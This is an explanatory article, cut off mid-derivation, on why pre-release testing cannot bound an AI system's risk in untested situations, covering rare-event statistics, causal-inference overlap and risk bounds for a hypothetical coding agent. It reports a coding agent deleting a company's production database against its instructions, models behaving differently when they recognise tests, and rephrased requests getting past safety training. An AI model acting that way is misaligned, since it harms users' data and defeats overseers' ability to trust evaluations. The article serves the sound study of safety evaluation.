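# The limits of testing a system whose behaviour lies outside observed data

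## What does it mean to test a system outside its observed data?

Companies usually test an AI system before releasing it. Testers give the system a set of tasks, record what it does and count the failures. People then treat the count as evidence about how the system will behave after release, with other users, tools and tasks. Only some of those later situations resemble the tests. Several researchers now argue that testing before release cannot bound the risk in situations that no test has covered.

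The problem is older than AI. Epidemiologists face it when they ask what a drug would do for patients who never receive it, and banks face it when they ask whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. Developers of general-purpose AI face a harder version because people use one system for so many different purposes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release test results and real-world behaviour. One cause it lists is that pre-release testing "cannot anticipate all future failure modes".

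### A test is a sample

Statisticians treat a test as a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in a test were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of questions. This assumption makes it possible to calculate an error bar for the average score. In Miller's worked example, a fictional model answers 65.5% of 5,000 mathematics questions correctly, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so its average over the whole population is probably between about 64% and 67%.

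The error bar measures only the chance variation in drawing questions from one population. It does not show how the system would score on questions from another. The simplest formula also assumes that the questions are drawn independently, which is often false. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

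For a system that carries out long tasks, "situations" can replace "questions". A situation is everything available to the system when it acts: the request, files, tools, permissions and history so far. A distribution is a set of possible situations with a probability for each. Tests draw situations from one distribution and real use draws them from another, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift.

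The support of a data-collection method is the set of situations that have some chance of appearing in its data. Overlap, which epidemiologists call positivity, is the condition that every case the question asks about had some chance of appearing in the data. Coverage is a graded version of overlap that measures how often the situations that matter appear in the data. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), whose title refers to tests in which the tester observes only inputs and outputs, illustrates the difference between coverage and overlap. Snow is rare in a self-driving car's tests, but the car's buyer lives in a region where nearly every trip is snowy. Snow is within the support of the tests, but their coverage of it is poor.

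A system may still work after a shift, as the car may still drive well in snow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, makes this point and adds that no general rule connects the size of a shift to the size of the danger. A small change confined to rare but consequential cases can matter a great deal even if average performance stays the same.

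What a buyer or a regulator wants to know is the deployment risk, the average harm (or the chance of failure) over the situations the system meets in use. Write $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ for the probability of situation $x$ in use and $L(x)$ for the expected harm when the system meets it. Then

$$R = \sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,L(x).$$

Test results can supply $L(x)$ for any $x$ the tests covered. A tester who knows both distributions can also correct for poor coverage by weighting each test result by $p_{\text{use}}(x)/p_{\text{test}}(x)$. If snow made up 1% of the test drives and all of the drives in use, each snowy test drive would get a weight of 100. The estimate would be correct on average but imprecise, because it would rest on few drives. Where $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ is zero, the weight is undefined and there is no test result to apply it to.

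In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) work through a version of this calculation for prediction models that move from one hospital to another. Their conditions include that the weight stays below some finite number for every kind of patient, and that the relation between a patient's features and the outcome is the same in both hospitals. They note that nobody can check the second condition directly from the data.

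Data identify a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. If the data and the stated assumptions only narrow the quantity to a range, it is partially identified. Identification does not depend on sample size. A million test drives on dry roads would not identify the risk of driving in snow unless the tester assumes something about how the two conditions are related.

### A coding agent with 3,000 clean tests

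Take a coding agent: a program, built on a language model, that writes and runs software with little supervision. Its developers run 3,000 test episodes, each of them one task from start to finish, and see no failure, where a failure is a destructive act such as deleting customers' data. After release, 95% of the agent's work resembles the tests. The other 5% gives it access to live databases, the ones that hold a business's current records, and no test included such access. The deployment risk then has two parts:

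$$R = 0.95\,r_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{database}},$$

where each $r$ is the chance of failure per episode in that kind of work. The 3,000 episodes bear directly on $r_{\text{ordinary}}$. How tightly they bound it is a question for the statistics of rare events. (Miller's error bar is the wrong tool here, because with no failures at all the formula returns a standard error of zero.) The same episodes contain no observation of $r_{\text{database}}$.

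Saying that the 95% "resembles" the tests assumes that it comes from the same distribution. Looking similar to a developer who skims the logs is not enough, because inputs can look familiar while the consequences of acting on them have changed.

The numbers are hypothetical, but a similar failure has happened. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. It did so with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, adds that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.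 Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

The incident is weak evidence about testing because it does not show which situations the developers had tried beforehand. It is still useful because the task began in a staging environment, which is meant for harmless trials, and ended in live data. A developer who sorted real use into "ordinary work" and "database work" by the task assigned would have put this episode in the wrong group.

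### Missed failures, unreachable situations and changed systems

A system that passes its tests can still fail in use for at least three different reasons, which call for different remedies. People tend to diagnose all of them the same way, as inadequate testing.

The tests may have been capable of revealing the failure but happened to miss it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simply rephrasing a harmful request, for instance in the past tense, got around a model's safety training, and any tester could have tried that. In the running example, the agent might delete files once in many thousands of attempts at an ordinary coding task. More tests of the same kind would eventually expose this failure, and the developers can work out how many they need.

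A situation may also be missing from the data because the tests could never have produced it. If the test environment has no live database, running more episodes will not show how the system behaves with one. Situations can be out of reach because testing them would do harm, because testers lack a tool or kind of user that the system will later encounter, or because they involve something that does not exist yet. Developers then have to change what the tests can reach, or find some reason to think that behaviour in the tested situations carries over to the untested ones.

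A missed failure is hard to tell from an unreachable situation because neither appears in the records. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) illustrates this with a small table of people who did or did not take some action, such as a treatment. One subgroup contains 15 people who took it and none who did not. Perhaps nobody in that subgroup could have gone without it. Or perhaps each person had a 1% chance of going without it, in which case a sample of 15 would include no such person about 86% of the time. Both explanations fit the table, so only background knowledge can decide between them. A larger sample would help only if the second explanation is true.

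AI developers are in a better position than epidemiologists in one respect, since they built the test environment and can check whether it contains a database. But they have to know to look for databases. Srivastava's analysis concerns models whose behaviour depends on an internal condition that the tester cannot observe, and for such a model there may be nobody who can list which features of the situation matter. The boundary is also partly practical. Zivich and colleagues discuss patients with a penicillin allergy, who occasionally receive penicillin by mistake. Their chance of getting it is above zero, but for most purposes a researcher should treat the combination as if it never occurs. A situation that would turn up once in a billion test episodes should be treated the same way.

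Finally, the records may be good but describe a different system. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. A language model with fixed settings is a policy, and so is a doctor's prescribing habit. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) defines off-policy evaluation as the problem of estimating how well one policy would do using data that another policy produced. The standard methods need overlap between the two policies' actions. If the old policy never took the action that the new one would take in a situation, the records contain no outcome for that action, however often the situation came up.

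Suppose the developers of the coding agent replace the language model inside it and keep the 3,000 old episodes as their evidence. Even for ordinary tasks, those episodes now describe the old model's choices. The developers can run the new model on the old tasks, which is often easy with software, whereas a hospital cannot treat last year's patients again. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of real conversations between users and an earlier model, and had a newer model write the next reply. But rerunning cannot fully recover what would have happened afterwards. A different reply leads the user to say something different, and a different command leaves the files in a different state, so the new model can end up in situations that never arose with the old one.

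### A weak and a strong form of the claim

"Testing cannot establish safety" can mean two quite different things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the other.

In its weak form, the claim is that tests give no useful bound on the risk in untested situations without an assumption that connects those situations to the tested ones. A bound of 1 always holds, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but it is useless. Liu defends a claim of this kind for AI agents in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, and calls the connecting assumption a bridge assumption. Without one, Liu argues, tests remain useful for debugging and for estimating risk over the distribution they sample, but they cannot certify a system for use beyond it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that passing ever more sophisticated tests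 is evidence of robustness within the tested domain but does not logically exclude different behaviour outside it.

The weak form needs only a mathematical argument. If two systems behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere, no test result can favour one over the other. The argument does not require either system to exist, or real models to resemble the one that behaves badly outside the tests. This makes the weak form very hard to deny, but it also limits its use, because the same argument applies to a kettle. People trust kettles in kitchens where nobody has tested them because they have good bridge assumptions about kettles. The open question about AI systems is how good the available bridge assumptions are.

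The strong form of the claim is that tests before release give no information about how a capable system will act in use. No theorem about hypothetical pairs of systems could establish this, because the claim is about the systems people actually build and needs evidence about them. The best candidate for such evidence is evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, its test results would be misleading even about situations that the tests appear to cover fully.

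In the running example, the weak form concerns $r_{\text{database}}$, so the 3,000 clean episodes still count as evidence about $r_{\text{ordinary}}$. Under the strong form, they would be worthless as evidence about either. The strong form looks too strong as a general claim, because Williams and colleagues used simulated conversations to make forecasts that were informative about how often OpenAI's models misbehaved after release. A defender could reply that those models were not yet capable enough for the claim to apply. The forecasts also came mostly from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and that part of the work excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

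## How many passed tests rule out a rare failure?

The 3,000 clean episodes in the coding-agent example are evidence about $r_{\text{ordinary}}$, the chance of failure per episode in work like the tests. Suppose the episodes are independent draws from the same distribution as ordinary use, the agent stays the same after release, and the testers notice every failure. How small can the developers show $r_{\text{ordinary}}$ to be under these ideal conditions?

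### The rule of three

An agent that fails with probability $p$ per episode gets through one episode with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ independent episodes with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

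$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With $n = 3{,}000$, it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000 episodes. The bound covers only the kind of work the developers tested, so $r_{\text{database}}$ could still be anything from 0 to 1.

The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, at most one in twenty sets of 3,000 episodes would contain no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. Calculating that chance would require a view of which rates were plausible before testing. The 0.1% is not an estimate of the rate either, and the rate may be zero. Still, a company that runs a million ordinary episodes a month could have 1,000 destructive failures a month, and this would be consistent with its test results.

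One observed failure raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3. Developers who see one failure therefore need about 4,700 episodes to support the same 0.1% bound. If they repair the fault, they have changed the agent, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

The episodes also have to be independent. Suppose the developers ran 300 tasks ten times each, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the task. Then the 3,000 runs provide only 300 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Miller corrected for this grouping problem in the DROP reading test.

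Testing time is inversely proportional to the failure rate that a developer will tolerate. The times below are illustrative and based on ten-minute episodes, with 100 copies of the agent running day and night.

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean episodes needed | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 6 years |
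| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 570 years |

More computers would shorten these times, but somebody would still have to check every episode for failures. Even a very low failure rate may produce many failures when a system is heavily used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

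### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined software whose failure could kill people. The requirements they considered allowed a failure probability of only $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ over a mission of one to ten hours. For one-hour missions at the strict end, meeting the rule of three would take three billion missions without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not feasibly quantify reliability at this level.

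Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One was to use reliability growth models. As programmers find and fix faults, the time between failures grows, and these models fit a curve to that record to predict how long it will eventually become. Butler and Finelli found that the models still needed an excessive amount of testing.

The other way to avoid billions of hours of testing is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Each version needs just 300,000 hours of testing without a failure to support its own figure. But the calculation depends on the failures being independent, and programmers make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. Confirming by experiment that joint failures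 are that rare would again take billions of hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly thought that demonstrating that software meets an ultrahigh dependability requirement is more often infeasible than building software that meets it. A flight-control program may fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can show this by running the program. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of software, but elsewhere describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by such techniques.

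How much these results matter depends on how strict the requirement is. If a customer would accept one destructive failure in 10,000 episodes from a coding agent, 30,000 episodes without one are enough, and a developer can run them in days. The results matter for AI systems where a single failure would be catastrophic or where the number of uses is enormous.

### Self-driving cars, ten years after the forecast

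In a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked whether test drives could show that autonomous vehicles are as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they are as safe. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

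Showing that the cars are better than people takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. It objects that this and similar estimates rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is a poor approximation when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial distribution, as the rule of three does. In 2016, developers were far short of even that distance. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that the most autonomous miles any developer had logged was about 1.3 million, and that even 10 million would be too few to draw statistical conclusions.

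Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, have now driven about that far. The company reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. At the rate it gave earlier, more than 4 million miles a week, they would have passed 275 million within a couple of weeks.

This does not settle the question Kalra and Paddock asked. Their figure assumes a record with no deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Waymo did not report fatal crashes separately in its analysis of the 220.6 million miles driven through March, saying it had too few miles for statistical significance. The record also combines many versions of the software, so it describes a series of systems rather than one. It covers only surface streets in places with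 little snow, whereas RAND's figure of 1.09 is an average over every kind of American road. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a related concern about the cars' reliance on pre-mapped urban roads.

The evidence is very good for less severe outcomes. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.23 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death, so 13 million miles without such a crash would have been enough to show that Waymo matched human drivers. Its actual rate through March was 0.01 per million miles. Counting a more common failure instead of the rare one is a sensible way to learn faster, but it assumes that the two rates rise and fall together. Waymo gives the hypothetical example of a technology whose crashes nearly always killed people, which would look very safe to anyone who counted only serious injuries.

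The forecast has held up in the way that matters most for testing before release. Waymo collected most of its 270 million miles in service, after it had decided on other grounds that the cars were safe enough to carry passengers.

### What prior evidence adds

Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian analysis uses what the developers knew before the first test. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and revises it as results come in.

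Each prior in one convenient family is equivalent to having already watched $m$ clean episodes. After $n$ more clean episodes, the 95% upper bound is about $3/(n+m)$, and this time the analyst can say that the rate has a 95% chance of lying below it. If the analyst knows almost nothing beforehand, $m$ is close to zero and the bound is again about $3/n$. To claim a rate below one in a million after 3,000 clean tests, the analyst needs a prior equivalent to about 2,997,000 clean episodes, so the tests contribute only about a thousandth of the evidence.

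Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no particular view of a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give it only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be free of failures is therefore only about even. An analyst can come out of a feasible test believing that the system will average a billion hours between failures only if they believed something nearly as strong before the test.

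A prior can also put some probability on the system having no fault at all. Suppose the coding agent may have a fault that would cause a failure in one episode out of 10,000. One engineer gives the fault a 50% chance and a more sceptical colleague gives it 90%. After 3,000 clean episodes, Bayes' rule lowers these probabilities to 43% and 87%. The changes are small because an agent with the fault would pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. If the fault caused a failure in one episode out of 1,000, the same tests would lower the two estimates to 5% and 31%, bringing them closer together.

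Relying on a prior is reasonable if there are good grounds for it. The developers might have a record of a million uneventful episodes with the previous model, but that record is relevant only to the extent that the new model resembles the old one, and the resemblance is a bridge assumption. Another 3,000 tests will do little to persuade a critic who doubts it.

### Extrapolating from near misses

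A car that misses a cyclist by an inch and a car that leaves plenty of room are both recorded as "no crash". Language models can be tested more finely. A model usually generates words at random, according to probabilities that a developer can read from the model or estimate by repeating the same prompt many times. These measurements may show that two prompts which each passed a single test have very different chances of producing a failure.

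*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model whose most likely answer to a harmful request is a refusal may still comply when sampled many times. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

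Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that had not happened yet. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries where this probability is highest, so they tried to predict how high the maximum would get as the number of queries grew.

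Their method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Among the highest scores, they assume that the fraction $S(\psi)$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ then gives the score to expect from the worst of $n$ queries. The method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three types of distribution. They assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is straight.

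To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. It underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

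That is impressive for ten data points, but it supports a safety claim only if the line stays straight. The experiments extended the line over at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect it to hold for billions of queries but could not check this. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even then the line could bend, because the ten worst queries in a small test may fail for a different reason than the worst in a billion. In the running example, an agent might become slightly more likely to delete files as its instructions get vaguer. A line fitted to vague instructions would predict that risk well, but it would miss a failure that only a particular error message or a planted trigger could set off.

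### Making rare failures common

Other researchers try to measure small probabilities directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, formalised the problem as finding the probability that a model's output has some property, given a distribution of inputs. If that probability is far below $1/n$, a test on $n$ random inputs nearly always finds no failures, so the tester cannot tell $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. Wu and Hilton used tiny models and an artificially simple kind of failure, the choice of one particular token (a word or piece of a word), which let them find the true probabilities by brute force, with about 4 billion random inputs for each distribution.

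One of their methods searches for inputs that produce the token, but when the token is very rare it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. Another works on activations, the numbers inside the network from which the model computes its next token. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning $n$ samples into $n^2$. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this second method overestimates the token's probability in practice, especially for the rarest tokens.

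Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event can be nine one-in-ten steps in a row, and a tester can estimate each step from a modest sample. The method came closer to the truth on average for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also needs a formula for how often extreme activations occur. They chose one with heavier tails than a bell curve, and traced some of their worst underestimates to cases where the real tail did not match it. They suggest that the method with the upward bias may be preferable for a safety audit, which seems right when a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm.

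Angell and colleagues studied full responses from larger models. They altered a model's activations to create an unsafe version of it, sampled from that version, and corrected for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of the answer counts as a thousandth of one. This is the weighting that corrected for too few snowy test drives, except that here the testers distort the sample on purpose. It matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 responses. (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), has a similar aim, but its experiments measured the readability of short stories and not harm.)

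The correction works only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues guarantee this formally by mixing in some of the original model, but a finite sample can still miss a type of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. The smallest estimates are also too small to check by ordinary sampling. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, far below anything that 10,000 ordinary samples could confirm. When they had another model reword the question, the estimate rose to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$, so a tiny risk for one wording doesn't guarantee a tiny risk for another.

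They then used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among unseen queries, and the predictions were accurate. But the test was easy, because nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of a question already used to make the forecast. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions and randomly split them between the data for making the forecast and the data for checking it.

Liu and colleagues do not use an unsafe version. Their method generates many responses in stages. Between stages, it copies some partial responses and drops others, so that it spends more effort on those that seem to be heading towards harm. Each partial response carries a weight, and the copying and dropping leave the total weight of each group of similar responses unchanged. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the method groups the responses, though the grouping affects how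 much the estimates vary. If nothing in the early words distinguishes a response that will turn harmful, the method has little advantage over plain sampling, and a run that returns zero is as hard to interpret as 3,000 clean episodes.

These experiments all concern single responses, but a coding agent might delete a database at its fortieth step, after reading files and error messages that depend on the previous thirty-nine steps. Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to conversations with several turns, in which the tester multiplies the corrections from each turn. The extension needs a simulator for the user's replies, and for a coding agent the simulator would also have to reproduce the files, tools and error messages.

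## What can be learned about cases that were never observed?

When a patient takes a drug, researchers can't observe what would have happened to that patient without it. Statisticians have worked out when data from other patients can provide this information, and what researchers can still conclude when it can't. Their results apply almost directly to the coding agent and its untested work with live databases.

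### The overlap condition

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, assign every patient two outcomes, one that would follow treatment and one that would follow no treatment. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Only one happens, so Rosenbaum and Rubin describe estimating treatment effects as, in a sense, a missing-data problem.

Simply comparing treated patients with untreated ones is misleading if doctors give the drug mainly to the sickest. Researchers therefore compare patients who have the same covariates, meaning recorded characteristics such as age and blood pressure. For this comparison to work, treatment has to be unrelated to the potential outcomes among patients with the same covariates $x$. This is unconfoundedness. Patients of every kind must also have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated:

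$$0 < P(\text{treatment} \mid x) < 1.$$

This is the overlap condition in its original form. To see why it matters, take the average outcome if everyone took some action $a$, written $E[Y^a]$. Zivich and colleagues set out the proof that records can reveal it:

$$E[Y^a] = \sum_x E[Y^a \mid x]\,P(x) = \sum_x E[Y^a \mid a, x]\,P(x) = \sum_x E[Y \mid a, x]\,P(x).$$

The first expression on the right divides the population into groups with the same covariates and averages over the groups. The next replaces each group with those of its members who took action $a$, which unconfoundedness permits. The last replaces their potential outcome with their recorded outcome, because the two are the same for these people.

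Without overlap, the proof fails at the step that replaces each group with its members who took the action. If nobody in a group could have taken action $a$, then $E[Y^a \mid a, x]$ is undefined because it is an average over no one. A larger sample does not help, because nobody in the whole population belongs to that group and took the action.

Testing an AI system is closer to the medical problem of applying a trial's results to people outside the trial. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024) state the conditions for this in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*. Every kind of patient in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the trial, but the trial may also include kinds of patient that the target population lacks. Likewise, tests must include every situation that comes up in use, but they may also include situations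 that never do.

Patients with the same covariates must also respond the same way, on average, inside and outside the trial. Ulichney and Coston described this condition for hospitals, and evaluation awareness would violate it.

### Impossible cases and unlucky samples

A case may be missing from the records because it was impossible or because the sample missed it by chance. Epidemiologists call the first a deterministic violation of overlap and the second a stochastic violation. Zivich and colleagues describe deterministic violations as a problem of identification and stochastic violations as a problem of estimation.

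Even chance violations do not always disappear with more data. If a covariate is continuous, such as exact age, any finite sample will be missing some values. The researcher then has to estimate results for the missing ages from neighbouring ones, which assumes that neighbouring ages are alike. Any remedy for a deterministic violation also works for a chance violation, but not the reverse, so a tester who cannot tell which kind has occurred should assume it is deterministic.

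Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, think the distinction matters less than this suggests. They argue that truly deterministic violations are extremely rare, because people sometimes receive treatments that the rules forbid. In a fixed dataset, both kinds of violation appear as regions with too little data. They would rather ask how near an observation must be to count as nearby, and how many nearby observations are enough.

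This argument is good for medicine, where human error produces the exceptions. It is weaker for software, because developers can completely cut off a test environment from live databases, though the PocketOS incident shows that this separation can fail. Ring and Schomaker are right that the cause of a gap makes little difference to developers who have finished testing and are looking at a fixed set of logs.

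Some gaps should not be filled. Zivich and colleagues imagine a study of how pregnancy affects heart disease in everyone in the United States, including people who cannot become pregnant. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that when treatment is impossible or certain for some people, it is philosophically difficult even to think about their other potential outcome. The coding agent does not have this problem, because the question of how often it would destroy data in a live database has an answer, even though the developers don't know it.

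### Why more information makes overlap harder

Researchers who record more about each patient are more likely to have recorded whatever influenced the doctor's decision, which makes unconfoundedness more plausible. But the same information makes the decision easier to predict, which reduces overlap. If they could predict the decision perfectly, there would be no overlap.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how demanding the condition becomes when there are many covariates. They studied strict overlap, which requires everyone's probability of treatment to stay between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed positive number $\eta$. Many modern estimators need strict overlap because they divide by this probability, and dividing by a number close to zero makes an estimate unstable.

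Under strict overlap, the treated and untreated groups must be very similar. No method can predict a patient's group from the covariates with accuracy above $1-\eta$. D'Amour and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart the two groups' covariates can be on average. With $\eta = 0.1$, groups of equal size and $p$ independent covariates with standard deviation 1, the difference between the groups' means, averaged over the covariates, can be at most about $2.7/\sqrt{p}$. That is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 covariates and 0.027 for 10,000.

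The limit shrinks as covariates are added because each covariate on which the groups differ gives a little information about who received the treatment, and strict overlap caps the total. The exception is when covariates are highly correlated, because new ones then mostly repeat information that earlier ones already gave.

A coding agent's situation may include thousands of lines of instructions, files and error messages, which contain many clues to whether an episode is a test. Suppose a program sorts test logs from real logs and gets 99% of each right. It then labels 99% of the real logs and 1% of the test logs "real". To make the tests match real use by weighting, the developers would have to give that 1% of test episodes an average weight of 99. Long tasks make the mismatch worse because differences build up from one step to the next.

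The program may be detecting features that have no effect on failures, such as dates or file names. Developers need overlap only in the features that affect how often the agent fails. But somebody has to decide which features those are, and the tests cannot show whether a feature affects failures if it never varied in them.

### Bounds without further assumptions

Where overlap fails, researchers can still use the fact that a probability lies between 0 and 1. The economist Charles Manski derived bounds from such facts in 1990. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, by Samir Khan, Martin Saveski and Johan Ugander, applies the same idea to decision rules by separating the part of an average that the records cover from the part they do not.

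Let $q$ be the share of use that the tests could not reach, and let $r_{\text{covered}}$ be the failure rate in the rest. The failure rate in the uncovered share is at least 0 and at most 1, so the deployment risk $R$ satisfies

$$(1-q)\,r_{\text{covered}} \;\le\; R \;\le\; (1-q)\,r_{\text{covered}} + q.$$

The two ends are exactly $q$ apart, however many tests there are.

For the coding agent, $q$ is 0.05. The rule of three puts $r_{\text{ordinary}}$ somewhere between 0 and 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The lower end of the range for $R$ is therefore 0, and the upper end is

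$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5.1%. Another 3,000 clean episodes of the same kind would reduce the upper end to 5.05%, and a total of three million would reduce it to 5.0001%. No number of them can bring it below 5%. If the developers could safely run just 300 episodes with live databases and saw no failures, the upper end would fall to about 0.15%. (Strictly, this figure combines two separate 95% bounds, which guarantees only 90% confidence in the total.)

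Most engineers would dismiss the idea of an agent that destroys the database every time. They would probably be right, but their confidence would come from what they know about other agents, not from these 3,000 episodes.

The calculation also assumes that the developers know $q$ and that the harm has a maximum. Before release, $q$ is a forecast of what customers will do. If customers use live databases in 10% of episodes, the upper end is about 10%. A failure probability has a maximum of 1, but if $R$ measures money or lives and nobody can name the worst possible loss, there is no upper bound.

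Worst-case bounds can still be useful. In Zivich and colleagues' small table, the subgroup where everyone took the action contains 15 of the 246 people, or about 6%. Treating the sample proportions as exact, the outcome would occur in 28.4% of people if everyone took the action. If nobody took it, the outcome would occur in 38.7% to 44.8% of people, depending on what would have happened to those 15. The action therefore lowers the rate by 10 to 16 percentage points. This conclusion holds despite the gap in the data because the gap is small compared with the effect. But a safety claim usually concerns a very low failure rate, so even a small gap can be far larger than the rate developers want to establish.

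### Bounds from a smoothness assumption

To narrow the range, the developers need a bridge assumption. Khan and colleagues mainly study the assumption that outcomes change gradually. Let $\mu(x)$ be the chance of failure in situation $x$, and let $d(x,x')$ be some measure of the distance between two situations. The function $\mu$ is Lipschitz, with constant $L$, if

$$|\mu(x) - \mu(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$$

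for every pair of situations. In other words, the chance of failure never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance.

Each tested situation then limits what can happen in an untested one. If the agent fails 1% of the time in a tested situation $x'$, its failure rate in $x$ can be at most 1% plus $L\,d(x,x')$. The developers calculate this limit from every tested situation and keep the lowest:

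$$\mu(x) \le \min_{x' \text{ tested}} \big[\mu(x') + L\,d(x,x')\big].$$

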